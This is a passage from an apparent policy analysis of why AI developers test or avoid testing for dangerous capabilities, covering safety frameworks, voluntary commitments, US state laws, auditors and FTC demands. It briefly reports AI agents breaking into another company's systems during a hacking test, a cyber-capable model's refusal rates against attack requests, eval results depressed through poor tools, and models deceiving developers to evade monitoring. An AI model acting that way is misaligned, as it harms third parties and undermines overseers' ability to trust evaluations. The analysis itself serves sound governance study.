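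Kuehnert and colleagues think officials should use the factsheet to start a conversation and then ask for demonstrations, tests or an outside evaluation. Few officials could manage an outside evaluation alone. One interviewee works for a city of just over 20,000 people, which is unlikely to have anyone who can test an AI system. But the coalition has more than 600 public bodies as members, and they could share the cost of testing a product that many of them buy. A small vendor would find it much harder to refuse a test that hundreds of possible customers had asked for than to put off one city's questions.

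## Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments: when they reward testing and when they discourage it

Frontier developers set many of their own rules for dangerous capabilities. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which of these capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each capability has a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or wait.

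The developer usually writes the framework, runs the tests and judges the results, so having a framework doesn't mean accepting outside tests. But the framework helps determine how much the developer loses from a bad result, and a developer that expects to lose a lot has less reason to let anyone look for one.

### One model from threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. At the High level, OpenAI promises not to release a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

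OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it either by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in August 2026, was the first model to reach this threshold.

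| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | The large run now met the new safety and security requirements | Restarted that run |
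| 1 September | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were good enough for release | Announced that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features first |
| 3 September | No new finding | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public set of exercises in attacking known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

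OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI had further filters and monitoring for requests that Astra didn't refuse.

In its safety overview published at launch (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The launch came less than four weeks after the first warning. The process worked in the sense that a test result changed what OpenAI did. But words such as "many" and "sufficiently" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI's own leaders made the judgements.

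### The price of looking

Responding to a finding like this is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The company also describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Astra's test results were only one cause of the delay. A few weeks earlier, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its security partly in response, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the threshold. The incident also shows that testing for a dangerous capability can itself do damage if the test environment isn't secure.

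The rule of thumb for voluntary tests needs a small change here, because the developer is deciding whether to look for a danger, not whether to show off a product. Let q be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability and C the cost of testing for it. Let D be the cost of the delay and safeguards that follow a finding. If the developer doesn't look, let r be the chance that the capability comes to light anyway, perhaps through an accident, and H the cost to the company when it does. A developer that cares only about its average return will look when

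qrH > qD + C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q = 30%, r = 20%, H = 60, D = 20 and C = 1. The expected cost is 3.6 without testing and 7 with it. The developer does better by not testing, and the framework's required response makes testing less attractive than it would otherwise be.

A developer with one product line bears most of D. While it waits, rivals can take customers from its whole business, whereas Google can still sell advertising if its next model is late. The developer loses less than its total revenue because its older models stay on sale. An accident would also hurt a single-product firm more, which raises H and gives it more reason to look. But if dependence on one product raises both D and H by half, the expected costs become 5.4 for not looking and 10 for looking, so the gap in favor of not looking grows from 3.4 to 4.6.

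A dangerous-capability finding may also hurt a developer less than a failed product test, such as one showing that an X-ray program is worse than its customers thought. A model that crosses a cybersecurity threshold is more capable than customers thought, and companies that defend computer networks may want it more as a result. OpenAI planned to give such customers wider access to Astra's advanced features after the first testers.

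The wording of the threshold can reverse the incentive. On 7 August OpenAI acted before it had shown that Astra had the capability, because it could not rule it out. If a developer must pay for safeguards until it can rule the capability out, avoiding tests no longer saves money. In the example above, a test that costs 1 offers a 70% chance of avoiding a cost of 20, so the developer gains 13 on average and should run it.

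Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument, when a model crosses a threshold, that it will not cause the harm in question. The remaining weakness is that the developer often decides when a capability is plausible enough to need ruling out.

### Promising before the results are known

Defenders of safety frameworks can reply that a developer doesn't choose afresh each time whether to look. It promises to test before it knows the results, and the promise removes the option of not looking. This works only if breaking the promise would cost the company something. If that cost is X, the developer keeps its promise when

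qrH + X > qD + C

In the first example, X must be more than 3.4, but the required amount changes as the developer learns about its model. When the developer makes the promise, the capability may seem unlikely, with q at 10%, and any X above 1.8 is enough. By the time the test is due, the staff may have seen the model do things that raise q to 90%, and X must then exceed 8.2. If the developer would lose 5 by breaking the promise, the promise is therefore credible when it is made but no longer credible when the test is due.

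A company can also rewrite its promise instead of breaking it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a second list of what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

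Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It has promised to follow the stricter list in some circumstances where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. The argument is reasonable, but any company that found its old promise too burdensome could also use it. Anthropic says that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the promise before having to keep it. Changing the promise openly is better than quietly ignoring it, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on the company's next promise.

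Nine months later, Anthropic crossed one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to run at twice the normal pace, with that automation as the probable cause. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at twice the pace must multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Anthropic at first warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company amended the prospectus on 10 November 2026 to report that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A safety document dated the day before had concluded that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own.

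Anthropic, which depended on one family of models, therefore announced an awkward finding about them in the month it sold shares to the public. That counts against the fear that such companies won't look for problems. But investors could have sued if Anthropic had hidden the finding, and crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause. Instead, its plan calls for ambitious security projects, fuller records of its AI development, regular checks of Claude's behaviour and outside review. A lighter response gives companies less reason to avoid an honest finding, but it also protects the public less when the finding is serious.

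On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can hold back without a binding promise, but outsiders can't count on it in advance.

Outside reviewers can make a company's promise more credible by checking whether the company kept it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the review's conclusions depended on it. Readers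 got no such notice when OpenAI's staff approved METR's report on GPT-5 a year earlier.

According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, its independent trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026 and has had to approve the reviewers, so managers who want an easy review can no longer choose the reviewer alone.

### Who signed and who complied

Governments have tried to get companies to make such promises jointly. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised internal and external security testing before releasing major new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing is optional, but companies that sign can use the code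 to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Commitment | Signatories that mainly sell AI models or training data | Signatories with a wider or different main business |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 to 2024 | Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI | Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Amazon, G42, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung |
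| EU code, major developers by August 2025 | Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI, and xAI for one of three chapters | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft |

Meta, a large company with many products, refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI, which mainly sold a chatbot, signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Product range therefore doesn't explain which companies refused all or part of the code.

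Product range doesn't clearly explain who followed through. By the end of 2025, at least four of the seven AI specialists that signed in Seoul had published a safety framework (Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and xAI), as had at least six of the eight other companies (Amazon, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Naver). That is 57% of the specialists and 75% of the others, but one more specialist would have raised the first share to 71%.

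In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company with good but undisclosed security also gets zero. OpenAI is also only one concentrated company, so its top score is weak evidence about concentrated companies in general.

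Signing carried little risk for these companies, because none of the three documents set a penalty for breaking a promise. The EU code comes closest, since the law behind it has penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its safety practices fit the code and California's frontier AI law. Keeping a commitment that helps meet a legal duty saves a company work it would have to do anyway.

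### Two proposals from November 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present this as a starting point for shared safety standards. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

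An agreement of this kind could lower the expected cost of looking. Part of D is the direct cost of safeguards, and the rest is business lost to rivals that don't wait. If the 20 in the earlier example consists of 8 for safeguards and 12 lost to rivals, a limit that binds everyone reduces D to 8. The expected cost of looking then falls from 7 to 3.4, just below the 3.6 that the developer expects to lose by not looking. The proposal should appeal most to companies that depend on their models, since they have the most to lose by waiting alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

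OpenAI also suggested perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can't avoid a limit based on overall ability by not looking for specific dangers. But two models that predict text equally well may differ in how much they help an attacker, so a general score can't replace tests for particular capabilities.

The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. If nobody checks compliance, a developer that waits can't be sure that its rivals are waiting too, so it again has to include the 12 lost to them in its calculation.

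On the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Two of its four aims are for independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and for developers to be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Britain also offered companies independent evaluation by its AI Security Institute.

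The compact could provide the checker that OpenAI's proposal lacks, but in early December it was still a plan. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until the compact or the law is in place, a developer can still decline the institute's offer.

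### Comparing ways to design a test

The organisers of a test can change companies' incentives without waiting for a treaty. The next table applies the original rule of thumb to two of the invented companies from earlier, both of which refuse an ordinary test. Each has an 80% chance of passing, gains 20 if it passes and loses 50 on the product if it fails. If it fails, the single-product firm loses a further 30, and the diversified firm, which has a famous name to protect, loses a further 100. Taking part costs each firm 2.

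| Design | Assumed effect | Single-product firm: gain against loss plus cost | Diversified firm: gain against loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public test | None | 16 against 18, refuse | 16 against 32, refuse |
| Confidential first result and time to fix faults | Chance of passing by publication rises to 90%; cost rises to 4 | 18 against 12, accept | 18 against 19, refuse |
| Shared funding | Taking part is free | 16 against 16, undecided | 16 against 30, refuse |
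| Buyers require a test | Refusing loses sales worth 10 | 26 against 18, accept | 26 against 32, refuse |
| A light check as a first step | Chance of passing is 90%, passing is worth 12 and cost is 1 | 10.8 against 9, accept | 10.8 against 16, refuse |
| A test that is hard to game | Chance of passing falls to 75%; passing is worth 30 | 22.5 against 22, accept | 22.5 against 39.5, refuse |

The single-product firm changes its decision more often mainly because it starts much closer to accepting, so the size of each change in expected loss plus cost is more informative. Time to fix faults makes a public failure less likely. This lowers the expected loss plus cost by 6 for the single-product firm and by 13 for the diversified firm, which has more to lose from a public failure. If buyers also required the test, the diversified firm would compare 28 with 19 and take part.

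**Confidential results and time to fix.** Keeping the first result private can easily lead to selective reporting. The organisers can prevent this by announcing who has entered and setting a date for publishing the final result, whatever it is. They can also publish the names of those who decline, as proposed for medical AI. For frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and senior managers, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter or redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also expect a finding to lapse automatically once the system has changed too much for it to hold, which would limit how long a bad result can hurt a company with only one product.

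**Funding.** Free tests make little difference to either firm in the table, because the fee is tiny compared with the damage from failing. They matter far more to a start-up for which the same test might cost 10. In frontier AI, who pays matters mostly because an auditor that depends on the company for its income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. A fund that all developers paid into would make an auditor less dependent on the company it examines.

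**Buyers.** A customer that insists on a test has the most power over a company with nothing else to sell. A diversified firm can afford to give up the contract, as Amazon could with face recognition, unless the customer also buys its other products. If a government made its cloud-computing contracts depend on an AI audit, refusing could cost a large technology company far more than 10. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

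Buyers may find that a test is worth paying for. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

where E is the expected return, σ measures how uncertain that return is and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a return of 100 from a system, with σ = 40 and λ = 0.5. The system is worth 80 to it. If an independent test halves the uncertainty, the system is worth 90, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to 10 more for it. Some of that becomes the vendor's certification gain.

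Tomei and colleagues expect insurers to have a similar effect by charging less for well-tested systems, as some already do for companies with good cybersecurity. They also note that many products share the same underlying models, so one fault could cause losses across several industries at once. Insurers can't easily spread that risk, and it is greatest for the few developers whose models most others use.

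The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose could let a nervous company start with a light audit and move up later, but only if buyers pay attention to the level. If buyers treat every audit alike, companies will stop at the lowest level. If they notice the difference, a company that stays at level 1 while its rivals reach level 2 will look as if it has something to hide, and unravelling can begin again at level 2. A deeper audit exposes nearly all of Anthropic's business, while at Amazon it could expose just one division.

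Developers who know exactly what a test contains can train for it and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who wants AI systems to be good at every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The paper proves that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result, because such a test gives developers no reason to work on anything outside it.

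One proposed remedy is to draw the test at random from tasks that the evaluator keeps private. A developer that can't predict the questions does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. This can include problems it hasn't disclosed, if it suspects that the evaluator knows about them too.

The protection wears off as the developer sees more of the tasks. Let N be the number of tasks that matter, m the number the evaluator has revealed so far and B the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter, the loss to society from its specialising is at most

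4B × m/(m + N)

With N = 1,000, an evaluator that reveals 10 tasks in each of five rounds keeps the loss below about 0.19B. If it reveals 100 each time, the formula gives a bound of 1.33B, which offers no protection because the loss can never exceed B. But a score based on 10 tasks is about three times as noisy as one based on 100, so buyers would find it less useful. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can avoid this trade-off in the long run if it keeps adding newly discovered tasks.

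Hidden tests favour companies with good all-round products, whatever else they sell, and hurt those that prepared only for the published questions. However, this result comes from a theoretical model in which the developer wants a high score. Developers do want one when an evaluator tests whether an AI model refuses harmful requests. When the evaluator is looking for a dangerous capability, the developer may prefer a low score, and it can get one by giving the AI model poor tools or too little time. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent that, so the evaluator needs enough access to run its own tests with good tools and enough time.

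## Laws that require reports and audits above a size threshold

A law can require a company to have its product tested, but many disclosure laws only require the company to reveal what it already knows. Economists have found that such laws can backfire, because a company that never tests its product has nothing to reveal.

### A duty to tell and a duty to test

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined a seller that can test its product for free. If the seller may keep the result private, unravelling leads it to test and publish whatever it finds, because buyers know it could have tested and would take silence as a sign of a bad result. But if the law makes sellers publish every result they have, buyers can believe a seller that claims to have none, so the seller can safely choose not to test.

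Suppose none of the five X-ray vendors knows its own figure, and the law requires them to disclose any test results. An untested program sells for the average, 60. A tested program sells for whatever figure the test shows, which is also 60 on average. A vendor with many products might test anyway out of curiosity, but a single-product firm that could not survive a figure of 20 is better off skipping the test and selling for a certain 60.

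Polinsky and Shavell study the more realistic case in which testing costs money and the firm can adjust its price once it knows the risk. In a simple version of their model, a firm's profit is

(10 − h)²/4

where h is the harm that buyers expect from each unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product is equally likely to do no harm (h = 0) or a harm of 4. Half the firms can test for 1.2, and the other half would have to pay 8.

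| Firm's profit before the cost of testing | Free to stay silent | Must reveal what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and found safe | 25 | 25 |
| Tested and found dangerous | 13.4 | 9 |
| Not tested | 13.4 | 16 |
| Average gain from testing | 5.8 | 1 |

When firms are free to stay silent, those that can test at a cost of 1.2 do so. Two-thirds of the silent firms then haven't tested, and a third are hiding a dangerous product. Buyers therefore expect a harm of about 2.7 from any silent firm, which gives the profit of 13.4. Under a duty to disclose, the gain from testing is only 1, so no firm tests. The duty makes testing less attractive because a firm can no longer hide a bad result and buyers no longer suspect an untested firm of hiding one.

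Either rule can be better for the public. Without the duty, a quarter of firms publish good results, but another quarter know their product is dangerous and do not disclose it. With the duty, no firm conceals a danger, but buyers learn nothing about any product.

A duty to test as well as disclose would prevent firms from choosing to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell leave this duty out of their model because a government that doesn't know each firm's testing costs can't tell which firms should test. In the example, society gains at most 2 from each test, so making the second half of the firms spend 8 would be wasteful. The stent model also supports caution about required testing, since a moderate minimum did much better than a slightly higher one.

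Liability changes the result only if the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm then has no reason to hide a danger, but testing still gains it only 1, from setting a better price, so even firms that could test at a cost of 1.2 don't. If a firm pays only when it was careless, careful firms pay nothing and the figures in the table don't change.

### What three American states require

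California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026, but its main duties start in 2028.

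All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that no human supervises.

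The table shows the main duties of large developers. The New York column follows the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026).

| Duty | Kind | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Disclosure, and testing if the framework promises it | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Summarise risk assessments and their results when releasing a model | Disclosure to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
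| Summarise assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Disclosure to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Let an outsider test the model | Testing | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

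The safety framework comes closest to a duty to test. It must describe how the developer checks for dangerous capabilities, and a developer that promises a biological weapons test before each release breaks the law if it skips one. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can later drop a burdensome test if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", words that California's law lacks, so a vague promise may be harder to defend in New York.

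The summaries that developers publish at release cover only assessments under the framework. If staff run an extra experiment and get an alarming result, the developer can leave it out, though it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, being free to omit such results encourages staff to look for problems that the framework doesn't name. However, the public may never hear about what they find.

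Incident reporting is more open to deliberate ignorance. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the 72-hour deadline in the other two states can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer that barely monitors its models will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer. Developers with poor monitoring are the least likely to notice one type of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

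The auditor required by Illinois's law checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may limit note-taking and require that the documents be read on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit should expose a developer that skips tests it promised, but it is easy to pass if the framework demands little.

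An earlier version of New York's law, described in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also required an annual audit, but the final text doesn't. This may matter little in practice, because a developer that operates in all three states must satisfy the strictest law. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard".

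The fines are too small to change a large developer's decisions. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, lost customers and investor lawsuits would cost it far more than the fines, and the laws help mainly by giving the public, customers and investors something to react to.

### Companies below the thresholds

The California legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Its thresholds depend on the size of the model and the company, not on how much the company relies on a single product. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to have the same duties as Google. The makers of eye-screening software, the face recognition specialists and Upstart almost certainly fall outside the laws, because their products need far fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations.

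The most important gap is for a new developer with plenty of investors' money and few customers. If its revenue were below $500 million, it could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments or hire an auditor. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large developers can be fined for breaking those duties.

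A fast-growing developer can also pass the revenue threshold before it legally counts as large. A hypothetical developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would become large only in January 2029, and Illinois would then give it 90 days before the audit duty began. Anthropic has grown at a similar rate, with revenue rising thirteenfold from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026.

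The rule on affiliates makes diversified firms more likely to count as large. If two laboratories have equally powerful models and revenue of $50 million each, but one is independent and the other belongs to a retailer with sales of $10 billion, only the retailer's laboratory counts as large. If single-product firms were the most likely to avoid tests, the rule would place the extra requirements on the firms that needed them less, though the retailer can more easily pay for the paperwork.

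A company just under the revenue threshold has little reason to stay there. If complying cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.006% for one with $50 billion. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, but still too small to justify turning away customers.

Developers can control computing more easily than revenue, so the computing threshold is more likely to affect their behaviour. A developer could plan to stop training at 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations, but fine-tuning counts too. A model that took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune exceeds the threshold. Developers are also finding ways to get more capability from the same computing, so a fixed threshold may eventually miss dangerous models. The laws are too new for anyone to tell whether developers are deliberately staying below the threshold.

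California's legislature accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. A threshold based on how much of a company's value comes from one product would be hard to enforce, since few companies publish that figure.

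### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Several legislatures want to create a class of examiners called independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues describe them as licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements for safety and trustworthiness.

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a law on organisations that assess AI developers. An organisation can earn the state's approval by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut has a pilot with up to five such organisations, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence that gives it some help in civil lawsuits. This is an unusually direct benefit of certification, and it should appeal most to a single-product firm that one large lawsuit could bankrupt.

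Two proposals in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June has a similar schedule and would also override some state laws. Neither had passed by October.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the auditor still relies on the developer for next year's contract.

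Developers may also prefer tests that reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model a seller that doesn't yet know its product's quality and can choose which test to use. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, because sellers choose the test that makes an uncertified product look as bad as possible.

If the pass mark is 40, every one of the five X-ray programs but the worst passes. A pass is worth 70 on average, and buyers value a program without a certificate at only 20. But a hospital can't tell the program worth 100 from the one worth 40. If a regulator raised the pass mark to 80, a certificate would be worth 90 and the hospital would learn much more from it. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a higher standard can also cut wasteful spending on tests.

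Illinois's audit is partly a pass/fail test, since the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied". But the auditor must also describe important deviations and explain the methods used, so readers can learn more than whether the developer passed.

Kalkar and colleagues want a shared fund to pay the verifiers. If a company disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would choose another verifier to review it and pay for the review from a reserve. A neutral authority would settle disputes over access to information. Verifiers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding documents.

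New York and Illinois will both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. Illinois could add audit fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still fund the audits, but auditors would no longer need to please them to get more work.

Having officials assign auditors would create other problems, because officials can choose badly or give in to political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues also note that qualified evaluators are few, and that many of them know developers' staff socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. Assigning auditors from such a small group wouldn't make their views more varied. The paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger market, though warning about a shortage of independent people does little to promote their services.

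### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A duty to disclose works only if officials can find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell observe that governments have powers that private parties lack, including subpoenas and testimony under oath. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, used such powers against the two most concentrated large developers.

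Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported that the FTC had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to one unnamed person cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same person said the agency would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

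*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Demands like these could make developers warier of recording test results. The agency uses them to gather evidence for possible lawsuits, and a written record of a dangerous result would be useful for that. In the earlier example, a firm gains 5.8 from testing if it can hide a bad result, but only 1 if it can't. Device makers had the same worry about the FDA's improvement programme. If the agency also approaches outside evaluators, hiring one creates a second set of records that the developer doesn't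 control. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests, but that doesn't protect them from a federal subpoena.

Developers may also have less reason to publish good results. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that when investors can sue a company for hiding bad news, it voluntarily discloses less of its good news. If the threat of a lawsuit makes companies disclose bad news, investors can take silence as a fairly good sign, and a company with good news has less need to publish it.

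However, a company with no records can't show that it was careful. The state laws also make it risky to stop testing, because a large developer must follow its framework and, for five years, keep unredacted copies of what it publishes. The FTC also asked for marketing material, so a developer that advertises its model as safe needs test results to support the claim. Marinovic and Varas themselves conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get companies to disclose information, particularly when they would otherwise guard it as proprietary.

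Which effect is stronger may depend on how much it costs to fix what a test finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious fault. Lawsuits over it will cost the developer 40 if it never tested, 80 if it recorded the fault and did nothing, and 10 if it recorded the fault and fixed it. If the fix costs 20, testing and fixing costs 30 in total, which is less than the 40 for never testing. If the fix costs 50, the total is 60, and the developer loses less by not testing. A fix that delays the release of a single-product firm's main model can easily be that expensive.

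Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly said that it is keeping fewer records because of the investigation, but a company doing so would be unlikely to announce it. Two weeks after the demand for testimony, Anthropic still reported that it had crossed its AI research threshold, although securities law gave it a strong reason to do so. The investigation is more likely to affect optional experiments, where staff can choose not to run a test, or to discuss the result without writing it down.
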